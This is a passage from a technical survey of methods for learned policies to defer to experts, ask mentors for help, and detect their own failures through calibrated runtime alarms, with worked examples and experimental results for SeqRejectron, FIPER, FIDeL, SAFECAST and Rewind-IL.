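In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari (2025) describe one-time deferral, which chooses a point in a sequence from which the expert completes the rest. It minimises the model's loss before that point plus a penalty for using the expert afterwards. Suppose a model's first six outputs have a total loss of 0.05 and its last four add 0.30. If the penalty is 0.04 per expert output, deferring the last four gives a total of 0.21, compared with 0.35 for never deferring and 0.40 for deferring everything. If the penalty is 0.10 per output, never deferring gives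 the lowest total of the three.

A single handover partway through a task suits experts that can finish a job but cannot supply one step at a time, such as a route optimiser that completes a partial tour of cities. In tests on such tours and on news summaries, partial deferral gave a better trade-off between cost and accuracy than deferring whole outputs. But the method picks the handover point from the initial input, so it cannot react to later events such as a skid. Rayan and Tewari also do not consider a change of environment. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), each question to an expert also carries a fee, and the learner can correct the answer instead of having to follow it.

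Handovers can also supply training data, but the best time to hand over for training may not be the safest. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), late takeovers can make the retrained policy much worse, since they may show a robot how to return to its path but not how to avoid leaving it. Very early takeovers can also make training less effective. In a *TimelyDAgger* (2026) experiment, a robot policy learned to open a drawer from a fixed number of expert actions. After retraining, it succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over immediately and 78% if the expert had waited until step 80. A plausible reason is that immediate takeovers use many of the expert's actions on steps the robot already performs well. These rates don't measure how often the expert rescued the original attempt.

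### Asking a mentor during deployment

A learner that can ask questions as it goes does not need the advance recordings from N that SeqRejectron uses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that starts with no recordings and has only one attempt. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do.

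Catastrophe here means any harm that later success cannot repair. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds without catastrophe is the product of the payoffs. With a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a payoff of about 0.99995 in every round.

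Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret, not just average regret per round, to approach zero as T grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor for help to approach zero. The learner never observes payoffs, because in reality we can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

A learner that cannot try things out needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. The assumption is that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. If x and x′ are a distance r apart, using the mentor's action for x′ at x lowers the payoff by at most L · r, for some constant L. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually need the same treatment.

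### Why occasional questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that if a learner relies on similarity alone and asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. This means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

The construction divides the inputs, which are random numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. The wrong action is slightly risky in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so the construction satisfies the similarity assumption.

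Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The learner can find the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. The average risk per wrong action is 1 in 40,000, but the learner's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000. Asking in all 10,000 sections would solve this case, but for any number of questions that is a vanishing share of the rounds, there is a harder case with more sections.

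### Learning when to ask

The way out is to limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The learner has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and one of two further conditions must hold:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when that learner sees the correct answer after every round.
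- The class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth, which means that no small region of inputs can be too likely in any round.

For example, the class of rules that brake above some unknown speed has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing speeds between the highest known safe speed and the lowest known unsafe one. The adversary can't keep doing this if the inputs are smooth.

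The algorithm for two possible actions then works as follows:

1. Give each candidate policy a weight, and draw one policy at random according to the weights.
2. In a small random share of rounds, ask the mentor and lower the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. This is Hedge, the method that SeqRejectron uses to choose validators.
3. Look up the nearest stored input at which the mentor took the action that the drawn policy now proposes. If it is too far away, ask the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

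The comparison in step 3 considers only inputs with the same action. A nearby bend where the mentor braked is no reason to accelerate.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the damage from each one is small because the learner only copies what the mentor did on similar inputs. If the learner brakes at x when the mentor would have coasted, it has seen the mentor brake somewhere close to x, so braking can't be much worse than coasting. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds with one-dimensional inputs and L = 1 give about 100 mistakes with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 each, or 1% in total. The learner asks the mentor for help in about 10% of rounds. As the number of rounds T grows, the number of mistakes rises, but the risk of each one falls faster.

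Without the similarity assumption, a single mistake could be fatal, and no learner can avoid all mistakes while rarely asking the expert for help, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

### Irreversible dynamics

The 2024 model evaluates the learner and the mentor on the same inputs, so it ignores a major difficulty of real environments: one action can determine every later state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to environments with no resets and infinitely many states, some of which the learner can never leave. The learner now also has to earn rewards.

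Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help, no learner can tell which is which until it is too late. Some earlier studies measured regret by comparing the learner with a better policy on the states the learner had reached. By that measure, a learner stuck in the bad state appears to perform perfectly, because all actions there are equally poor. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state.

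The proof shows that a guarantee of avoiding catastrophe is enough to bound regret in rewards, using almost the same algorithm as before. The payoff can stand for the chance of staying out of any chosen set of states. The learner never observes payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on that choice, and the guarantee covers every such set at once. The learner is therefore hardly more likely than the mentor to end up in any bad set of states. If the summed loss of payoff over T steps is at most R, the regret in rewards is at most (T+1) · R, because a wrong turn loses at most one unit of reward at each step.

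Both the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question then shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of state dimensions. The table shows this factor without constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Factor after a million steps | Steps until it falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

For a robot with a camera, the result is therefore a proof of principle. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, because it also needs exact distances between states and a lot of computation. They expect that starting from recorded data could improve the bounds considerably, since the learner would not have to ask questions across the whole space.

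### Recordings or questions

The two approaches need different things from the expert:

| | SeqRejectron with handover | Asking a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | Policy class, labelled runs from M, state-only runs from N | Policy class, a way to measure distances between states |
| Main assumption | The same expert acts in M and N | The mentor's actions carry over to similar states |
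| Limit on help | Share of runs with a handover in M | Number of questions in deployment |
| Limit on harm | Switched regret in N | Regret against the mentor in deployment |
| What the helper does | Drives for the rest of the run | Supplies one action at a time |

The mentor approach limits requests for help in the environment where the learner is working, because the learner improves with each answer. SeqRejectron's validators stay fixed, and it has no such limit under arbitrary shifts. However, the mentor approach still allows many questions early on, when every state is new, which SeqRejectron can avoid in familiar environments. Both guarantees apply to whole runs, but SeqRejectron's are averages over many separate runs, while the mentor approach's covers a single long run that can't be restarted.

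Neither approach accounts for the helper's time, and both need the helper to respond immediately. A car that makes ten decisions a second can't wait for a remote operator to advise on the next one.

### Asking without distances, and learning without a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an idealised agent that plans to maximise reward using a mixture of possible models of the world, without measuring distances between states. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large loss possible, for example −100. Once it has experienced steady rewards, it has little to gain from an untested scheme. A scheme with a 98% chance of earning 1 and a 2% chance of −100 has an expected value of −1.02, so the agent prefers a familiar plan worth 0.5. If even its best plan is worth −1 or less, a mentor takes over until the agent's confidence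 returns.

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The chance of a random takeover at a given step falls to 1% by the millionth step. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all steps. They also prove that only a mentor can be the first to cause an event that is simple enough to describe. This protects against catastrophes with a simple description, provided the mentors avoid them. The agent is a theoretical ideal that no computer can run exactly, so any practical version would be an approximation.

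A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner without a mentor that can only act or abstain in each round. If its inputs are independent draws from one distribution, a cautious algorithm can bring its average regret to zero, although the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm succeeds, because there is no safe way to discover where acting would be beneficial.

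## SeqRejectron in five simulated environments

Goel and colleagues tested a practical version of SeqRejectron on five simulated tasks in which an expert takes over whenever SeqRejectron stops the learned policy. In the changed environments, these handovers closed between half and nearly all of the performance gap between the learned policy and the expert. In the training environments, they happened in only 1.6% to 6.2% of runs. This version takes several shortcuts that the theorems do not allow, so the results show how well the idea works but do not test the theorems' bounds.

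### The tasks and their shifts

In *Pendulum*, a task from the widely used Gymnasium library of test environments, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright. The policy receives the pendulum's angular velocity and the position of its free end, but not its mass. In the test environment N, the pendulum is 40% heavier than in M. The motor is no stronger, so the pendulum probably needs extra swings to reach the top. Those swings would take it through combinations of position and speed that the recordings from M lack.

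The robot in Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* has two legs and four motorised joints. It earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. In N, its motors have 40% of their usual torque. The policy receives readings from the joints, the body and a range finder, but again none that directly measures motor strength.

The other three tasks are the Atari games Crazy Climber, Freeway and Space Invaders, with the default mode as M and a harder mode as N. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The main test used mode 3, which *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as having trucks in every lane. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes harder modes of Space Invaders, including some in which the invaders' bombs zigzag or fall faster and others in which the invaders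 disappear for a few frames.

All three games also had "sticky actions", meaning that with probability 0.25 the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Bellemare explains in *Introducing the ALE 0.6* that this penalises policies that rely on perfect reaction time.

Goel and colleagues trained each expert by reinforcement learning in both M and N, so a single expert performs well in both, as the theory assumes. The learned policy, or base policy, copied 30 recorded runs from M. The expert and base policy were deterministic in Pendulum, Crazy Climber and Freeway, and stochastic in Space Invaders and BipedalWalker.

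### Shortcuts in the practical version

The theory starts from every policy in the class that fits the recordings, but nobody can list all the neural networks that fit them. Goel and colleagues instead trained a pool of networks on the same recordings and kept the most accurate. In Pendulum, they trained 100 networks and kept those that matched every recorded action, which left between 8 and 80 depending on the run. In Freeway, they kept the 50 most accurate of 100.

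Solving the validator game then produced committees of three from the pool. The Pendulum experiment combined seven committees, the number the theory requires for 95% confidence, while the other tasks used one each. Even if the game is solved perfectly, a single committee of three may stop too late in up to a quarter of the recorded runs, on average.

In Space Invaders, BipedalWalker and one variant of Freeway, Goel and colleagues also trained the candidates to disagree with the base policy on recorded states from N. Rejectron's search for rivals has the same aim but requires the rivals to fit the training data perfectly. In six of the eight repeats of the Space Invaders experiment, Goel and colleagues used the 25 candidates even though none fitted the recordings well enough to belong to the version space of Theorem 2.

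To set the disagreement budget θ, they ran the policy 100 more times in M and chose, from a fixed list, the smallest θ that stopped at most 5% of those runs. This needs no expert actions and no data from N, so an engineer could do the same before deployment.

For deterministic policies, the resulting budget allowed more disagreements than in the theory, where a run stops at the first one. In Pendulum, the combined committee's threshold never fell below five disagreements, presumably because lower thresholds stopped too many runs in M. The policy can therefore act against a validator's choice several times before the expert takes over. This is riskier in a task like driving, where one wrong turn of the wheel may cause a crash, than in Pendulum, where the policy can recover from a few wrong pushes.

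Thirty labelled runs are also far too few for a meaningful guarantee, because Theorem 1's limit on the stopping rate is then above 100% even for a class of only 1,000 policies. The experiments don't test whether longer runs need more data, because each task has one fixed run length (200 steps in Pendulum, 500 in BipedalWalker and 2,000 in the games).

### How much the handovers recovered

Goel and colleagues measured soundness by switched regret, which counts the whole run, including the expert's part. They reported it as the share of the gap between the base policy and the expert that handovers recovered. Suppose the expert scores 100 in N, the base policy scores 40 when nothing stops it, and the policy with handovers scores 85. The handovers recover 45 of the 60 points, or 75%. A negative figure would mean that the handovers lowered the score.

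Each experiment consisted of eight repetitions, each with 100 runs in M and 100 in N. The base policy, the expert and the policy with handovers used the same random seeds, which reduces the effect of chance on the comparison.

| Environment | Change in N | Gap recovered in N | Stopping rate in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
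| Freeway | harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

A rule that ignored the states and handed over to the expert at the start of a random 5% of runs would have a stopping rate of 5% in M and recover about 5% of the gap in N. SeqRejectron did far better than this in all five environments, so the validators were responding to the change.

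The stopping rate in Crazy Climber exceeded the 5% budget, which can easily happen when only 100 runs determine θ. A rule that stops 6.2% of runs in the long term has about a 40% chance of stopping five or fewer in a sample of 100. Choosing the smallest θ that passes also favours values that stopped fewer runs in the sample than they would in the long term. An operator who needs a firm limit of 5% would have to use more runs or aim for a lower rate.

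Allowing the policy to stop more often in M recovers more of the gap in N. In Space Invaders, the share recovered rose from 61% at a stopping rate of 3.5% to 68% at 5%. However, much of the gap remained even when the policy used its full allowance.

The table does not show how much of the work the expert did in N, and switched regret does not penalise handovers. In Pendulum, one validator alone disagreed with the base policy in nearly every run in N, so the expert probably took over in most of them. The 99.8% shows that the rule detected the extra mass in time, but it doesn't show that the learned policy could do anything useful with a heavier pendulum.

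### Simple committees often did as well

SeqRejectron's main theoretical contribution is the game that chooses the validators. To test whether the game matters in practice, Goel and colleagues compared it with two simpler rules that use the same pool of networks. One picks the same number of validators at random. The other uses the whole pool, keeps a running total of the share of networks that disagree with the base policy at each step, and stops when the total passes a threshold.

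The game clearly outperformed the random committee in Pendulum. At a stopping rate of 5% in M, it left 0.2% of the gap, while the random committee left 27%. In the other four environments, neither simple rule differed from SeqRejectron by more than the noise between repeats. A plain ensemble is therefore a reasonable first choice for an engineer with a similar task, and the game is worth adding if the candidates differ a lot in how well they detect the shift.

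They evidently did in Pendulum. When the game could choose from only one or three randomly selected candidates, it left 51–69% of the gap unrecovered. With the full pool, a single validator recovered 96% of the gap.

The effect of committee size appears smaller than it otherwise might because Goel and colleagues set θ separately for each size. A smaller committee finds fewer disagreements, but a lower threshold can give it the same stopping rate in M. Single committees in Pendulum sometimes stopped after three disagreements, while the combined committee always allowed more. Neither pool size nor committee size made a clear difference in Freeway, and committees of 1 to 21 validators gave similar results in all three Atari games.

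### Validators that can disagree

How Goel and colleagues trained the validators mattered more. In BipedalWalker, validators that were further copies of the base policy, each trained on a random resample of the demonstrations, recovered only 16% of the gap, compared with 51% for validators trained to disagree with the base policy on states from N. Networks trained in the same way on nearly the same data can generalize in the same way, so their agreement in a new state is weak evidence that they are right.

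Freeway is an extreme case. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) reports that the game's difficulty switch changes the penalty for running into a vehicle. At difficulty 0, the expert took the same action in every training state, so a network can match the recordings perfectly by always taking that action. The copies never stopped a run, even in heavier traffic where the right action might be different. In this situation, a low stopping rate in M is not evidence of safety, because a rule that can never stop a run would also have a low stopping rate.

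The measure of disagreement was just as important for random policies. In Space Invaders, Goel and colleagues kept the same validators but replaced the Hellinger distance, which compares all the action probabilities, with a count of steps where the most likely actions differed. At a stopping rate of 5% in M, the share of the gap recovered fell from 68% to 4%. The count misses differences in probability when the most likely action is the same, as it was for the two drivers on the icy hill.

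### Shifts that leave the states familiar

SeqRejectron recovered much less when the shift was mild. With the walker's motors at 60% of normal torque instead of 40%, or with wind added, it recovered only 11–14% of the gap. After a single shove at the start of the run, it recovered nothing. The pattern was weaker in Freeway. Across seven game modes, the recovered share ranged from 68% to 94% and was lowest in mode 4, where traffic speed is closest to that in M.

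These percentages may overstate the harm, because a mild shift probably leaves a smaller gap to recover, and 89% of a small gap can be fewer points than 49% of a large one.

Goel and colleagues attribute the result for the shove to the later states, which resemble those in M. The validators learned from the same recordings as the base policy, so they tend to agree with it in such states. The gap in performance shows that the policy does worse than the expert despite this agreement. One plausible explanation is that the policy makes small errors that the validators share or that stay within the budget, and that a robot already off balance tolerates these errors less well.

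Setting θ in M makes this blind spot hard to avoid. Suppose the walker's total disagreement with a validator normally reaches 2 by the end of a run in M. θ then has to be a little above 2 to keep the stopping rate low. If the same small errors cause twice as many falls in N but the total still reaches only 2, the rule does not stop the run. A lower θ might catch the problem, but it would also stop most runs in M. More state-only recordings from N would not help much, since they show where the expert went but not how much harm a small error would have done there.

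Rules based on a policy's own confidence can have a similar weakness. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a policy trained on the video game CoinRun played a changed version in which it tended to pursue the wrong goal. It asked an expert for an action whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold, such as the 20th percentile of the values seen in training. Asking for help improved performance at every threshold tested. But with the threshold at the 20th percentile, the policy asked for help about 20% of the time in the changed game. This is about as often as it would have asked in training, so the frequency of its requests gave almost no sign that the game had changed.

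Detecting a shift also helps little if the expert can no longer recover. Goel and colleagues found that in Space Invaders, when the expert always took its most likely action, late handovers led to a lower score than leaving the base policy in control throughout. The expert must have done worse from the handover states than the base policy would have, even though it scored higher over complete runs of its own. An operator who plans to rely on handovers would therefore need to test the expert from the states where they happen.

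## Alarms for robot policies calibrated on successful runs

Goel and colleagues set SeqRejectron's disagreement budget by running the policy in the training environment and counting how often it stopped. Robotics researchers calibrate alarms in a similar way, but without an expert or a committee of rival policies. They compute a warning score at every step, collect a few dozen successful runs, and choose a threshold that such runs rarely cross. In deployment, the robot stops or tries to recover when its score crosses the threshold. If the environment stays the same, correct calibration limits the share of successful runs that false alarms interrupt, but it does not limit the share of failures that the alarm misses.

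### The 49th of 50 runs

The usual method, conformal calibration, sets the threshold by ranking. Suppose a robot has completed a task 50 times, and an engineer notes the highest score that each run reached. For n runs and a false-alarm target of δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these values, where

k = ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉.

With 50 runs and a target of 5%, (n+1)(1−δ) is 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest value.

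The argument for this rule relies on the runs being exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Independent runs of the same policy in the same environment are exchangeable, but runs from before and after a change in the lighting generally are not. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the 50 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the joint ranking. It crosses the threshold only if it ranks 50th or 51st, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. If the threshold were the 48th smallest value, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the target.

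The 3.9% is an average over all possible sets of 50 calibration runs. For a single set, there is about a 28% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% and a 3% chance that it exceeds 10%. A set of n runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/(n+1), so ten runs cannot support a target under 9.1%.

### One ranking per step, or one per run

Warning scores often follow a typical pattern over a run, for example starting low and rising when the gripper closes on an object. A constant threshold high enough to avoid a false alarm during the grasp may be too high to detect problems earlier in the run. Designers therefore often vary the threshold over time, and they can calibrate it in two ways.

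The first applies the ranking rule to each step separately. This limits false alarms at any given step but not over a whole run. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and in every successful run the score is 1 except at the grasp, when it is 5. The grasp is equally likely at any step. Among 50 calibration runs, the 49th smallest score at a given step is 1 unless at least two runs grasped at that step, so the threshold is 1 at about 91 of the 100 steps. About 91% of new successful runs grasp at one of those steps and set off a false alarm, although no more than 1% do so at any one step.

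Ranking the highest score of each run avoids this. Every successful run peaks at 5, so the threshold is 5 and none of them crosses it. But the alarm then misses a failure whose score reaches only 4.

The second way keeps a threshold that varies over time but calibrates it on whole runs:

1. Split the successful runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the average score at each step and how much scores usually vary there.
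3. For each run in the second group, find the largest amount by which its score exceeds the average, measured in units of the usual variation at that step.
4. Rank these largest excesses and take the k-th smallest, q.
5. Set the threshold at each step to the average plus q times the usual variation.

A run leaves this band at some step only if its largest excess is above q, so a single ranking of runs by largest excess covers all the steps together, and no union bound is needed.

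### Novelty and indecision

FIPER, the system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, is an alarm that combines two scores. It is for policies that randomly sample their next few actions, so the same camera image can lead to different plans.

The first measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. One neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on observations from successful runs. Its errors tend to be large on observations unlike the ones it trained on.

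The second score measures indecision. The policy generates between 30 and 256 plans from the same observation, and FIPER computes the entropy of the gripper positions they would lead to. Entropy is a better measure than variance because it stays low as long as the plans form tight clusters. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, its plans may lie far apart, which raises the variance even though the robot has two clear options.

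FIPER sums each score over a window of recent steps and sounds the alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. An unusually sized block therefore doesn't trigger the alarm if the policy's planned actions are still consistent. Requiring both also preserves any limit on false alarms, since the combined alarm can't sound more often than an alarm based on either score alone.

The tests covered three simulated tasks and two tasks on real robots, which were folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. Calibration used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real-robot task. About 70% of the test runs used altered conditions, such as different block sizes. The table shows averages over the five tasks and over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%. Alarm times are shares of the maximum run length and cover only the failures that FIPER caught.

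| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranking at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Constant, from whole runs | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Band, from whole runs | 72% | 16% | 47% |

FIPER's main results use the threshold in the first row, which its false-alarm guarantee does not cover. The guarantee covers the other two thresholds, but their false-alarm rates were still far above the average target of 5.5%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* attributes this to the altered conditions, since the guarantee holds only for runs like those in the calibration set.

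Two other departures from the theory may have contributed. The proof requires separate runs for training the novelty network and calibrating it, but the experiments used the same runs for both. Observations the network has trained on get lower novelty scores than new ones, so the threshold was probably too low. Ten real-robot runs are also too few to support most of the targets tested.

FIPER's accuracy was 78% with successful and failed runs weighted equally, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier methods. It ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for the chair, which had only 20 test runs. The researchers chose the window length and threshold type that worked best for each method on these same tests, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

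### Missed failures and late alarms

Suppose a policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, and an alarm ends a run whenever it sounds. At the rates in the table, separate thresholds at each step would catch 91 of the 100 failures but also end 315 runs that would have succeeded. The band would catch 72 failures and end 144 such runs. Most alarms would be false with either method, and the robot would complete 585 tasks with separate thresholds or 756 with the band, instead of 900. The earlier and more sensitive alarm may be worth the lost runs in surgery, but probably not in a warehouse, where a misplaced parcel does little harm and a person has to check each alarm.

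Calibration on successful runs cannot limit missed failures. If the score were a random number unrelated to the robot's behavior, the ranking rule would still hold false alarms to 5% of successful runs, but the alarm would sound in only about 5% of failed runs.

The same ranking method can limit missed failures if recordings of failed runs are available. If 50 failed runs are ranked by their highest scores, a threshold just below the second-lowest of those scores misses a new failure with a probability of at most 2/51. This bound requires the new failure to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and robots fail in more ways than anyone can stage safely. The threshold can also be lower than the one that limits false alarms, in which case no single threshold meets both targets.

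A high rate of caught failures can also hide late alarms, since an alarm that sounds after a cup has hit the floor still counts as a catch. Some delay is unavoidable. In the pretzel task, for example, a rope twisted about its own axis looks normal until the robot lays down one end and the rope springs back.

Other alarms are late because they effectively measure how long a run has lasted. Successful runs usually end when the task is done, while failed ones continue to the time limit, so a score that only grows will eventually separate the two. In FIPER's tests, accumulating a score over the whole run sometimes improved accuracy, but mostly by flagging runs that had already gone on too long.

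### Predicting success from a partial run

Another approach learns from labelled failures instead of treating everything unfamiliar as a warning. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to estimate, at each step, the probability that a robot would complete its task. Their stopping rule ends the run when the estimated probability of failure leaves a band calibrated on whole successful runs, so its guarantee covers the entire run.

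A straightforward way to train such a network is to push its estimate at every step towards the final outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, instead pushes only the last estimate in a run towards the outcome, and each earlier estimate towards the network's own estimate one step later.

Suppose ten runs reach a point where the robot has gripped a cup, and eight of them succeed. The cup started on its side in only one of the ten, and that run failed. A network trained on outcomes would predict a success probability of 0 for a cup that starts on its side. Temporal-difference learning would give an estimate of about 0.8, because the run reached the grasp, after which the robot usually succeeds. This estimate is better if the cup's starting position no longer affects success after the grasp.

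The experiments used four vision-language-action models to control simulated robots and two kinds of real robot arm. The main measure of detection was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50%. Because a run's length can indicate whether it failed, the comparison cut each run to the length of the shortest run of the same task.

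Simple averages of the policies' own confidence were almost useless, scoring between 40% and 57% on tasks that were not in training. One reason is that a policy can have low confidence about choices that don't matter, such as whether to open the gripper while the arm moves through empty air.

The effect of temporal-difference learning depended on the network and its inputs. For networks with memory that received only the policy's action probabilities, it improved detection on new tasks in all five combinations of policy and test set, in one case from 54% to 70%. For networks with memory that received the policy's internal states, it helped a lot in two of six combinations, including a rise from 57% to 68% on a real arm, but made little difference or worsened detection in the others. For networks without memory, it worsened detection in all six.

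The predictor can also help without stopping the robot. On three new simulated tasks, using it to choose among ten candidate actions at each step raised the success rate by 13 percentage points, to 55%. This required a simulator that could show the result of each candidate action in advance.

### Filtering out harmless anomalies

A person walking past in the background makes a camera image unusual without endangering the task. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a system meant to separate such cases from real failures. FIDeL first looks for anomalies, then uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text together, to judge whether each one matters.

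FIDeL stores the average appearance of each image patch, and how much it usually varies, at each moment of the expert's demonstrations. It compares a new image with all the stored moments and uses the closest match, so a robot does not set off the alarm just by working more slowly than the expert. FIDeL reports an anomaly when more than a chosen share of patches fall outside their own normal ranges. The vision-language model then receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a demonstration and a map of the suspicious regions.

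In one test by Rolland and colleagues, a learned policy controlled a soldering robot. When they counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal images that the detector passed fell by 23 percentage points. With a filter that can dismiss alarms but not create them, FIDeL passed 74.8% of normal images and flagged 85.8% of images showing a failure. The filter also dismissed a few real failures.

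These rates apply to single images, so the share of successful runs with at least one false alarm could be far above 25%.

FIDeL bases its bands on the largest deviations over whole runs, but these are expert demonstrations, not runs of the policy. A policy may succeed with movements that no demonstrator would make, so its successful runs are not exchangeable with the demonstrations and the limit on false alarms doesn't apply to them. The image-by-image comparison also misses mistakes in the order of steps. A robot that presses the right buttons in the wrong order may produce images that each look normal.

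### When the environment changes

If the environment changes after calibration, a new run is no longer equally likely to have each rank. Successful runs under new lighting, for example, might all score higher than the 50 old ones and set off the alarm. The alarm might also miss failures in the new environment because they look ordinary.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that their predictors handled new tasks much better than new robots and surroundings. On one real arm, the best version scored 80% on familiar tasks and 68% on new ones. On another real arm, a predictor trained in simulation scored only 54%, compared with 73% for one trained on that arm. The simulation-trained predictor's probability estimates had an average squared error of 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The researchers suggest that generalising to new robots and surroundings may require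 a different approach.

To prepare for changed conditions, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction, run the policy again, and use the new runs both to train a failure predictor and to calibrate its band. They tested this on a real robot arm, with clutter, new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. For one policy, with a false-alarm target of 10%, the altered runs raised F1 from 0.17 (roughly a tenth of failures caught) to 0.30 (about a fifth). Using the altered runs only for training raised it further, to 0.45, plausibly because the detector gives higher scores to successful runs in cluttered scenes, so including them in calibration raises the threshold and lets more failures through.

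An alarm that always sounded would have had an F1 of 0.73 for this policy, because more than half of its runs failed. The comparison shows that the calibrated detectors missed many failures. It does not show that a constant alarm is useful, because F1 does not count successful runs in which the alarm correctly stays silent. For a second policy, F1 averaged over targets from 10% to 90% rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 of a constant alarm.

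Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore exchangeability, and that detection may still degrade under changes they did not anticipate. Adding more kinds of change does not reliably help. In simulation, pooling all their alterations, including new lighting and table textures, generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions. SeqRejectron's limit on undetected mistakes holds under arbitrary changes, but it requires recordings of an expert in the new environment, which none of these alarms use.

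### Going back instead of stopping

A false alarm matters less if the robot can try again. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) combines an alarm with a way to return to an earlier point in the task. At each step the policy plans several actions ahead, so successive plans overlap. The alarm sounds when the new plan differs sharply from the previous one over the period both cover.

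Zheng and colleagues pool the frames from successful runs and set the threshold so that one frame in 1,000 scores above it. The limit applies to each frame, so up to half of successful 500-frame runs could trigger a false alarm. On one task, placing a cup and a box, the highest scores of successful and failed runs were far apart, so false alarms there may be rare in practice.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing plans can miss failures, because a policy that has drifted off course often continues with consistent actions that achieve nothing. A policy with several good options may also revise its plan when nothing is wrong, and calibration then raises the threshold. In FIPER's tests, an earlier score that also compares overlapping plans caught only 9% of failures in sorting and 35% in stacking. Zheng and colleagues assume that the policy has roughly one plan for each situation.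 They also object that detectors like FIPER can mistake harmless changes in appearance for failures.

Rewind-IL prepares for recovery by using a vision-language model to mark safe checkpoints in videos of the demonstrations, such as the moment just after a grasp. During a run, it tracks which checkpoints the robot has passed. After an alarm, it moves the arm back to its position at the most recent suitable checkpoint, discards the old plan and restarts the policy from there.

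Zheng and colleagues tested the system on six real tasks with a two-armed robot and three simulated tasks. They report that it substantially improved task success, even when someone deliberately disturbed the robot. In a fridge-closing task, the robot succeeded in 70% of runs when each checkpoint came from a single typical demonstration, but in 62% when each was an average of several, possibly because averaging two different ways to approach a door can give a position from which neither works.

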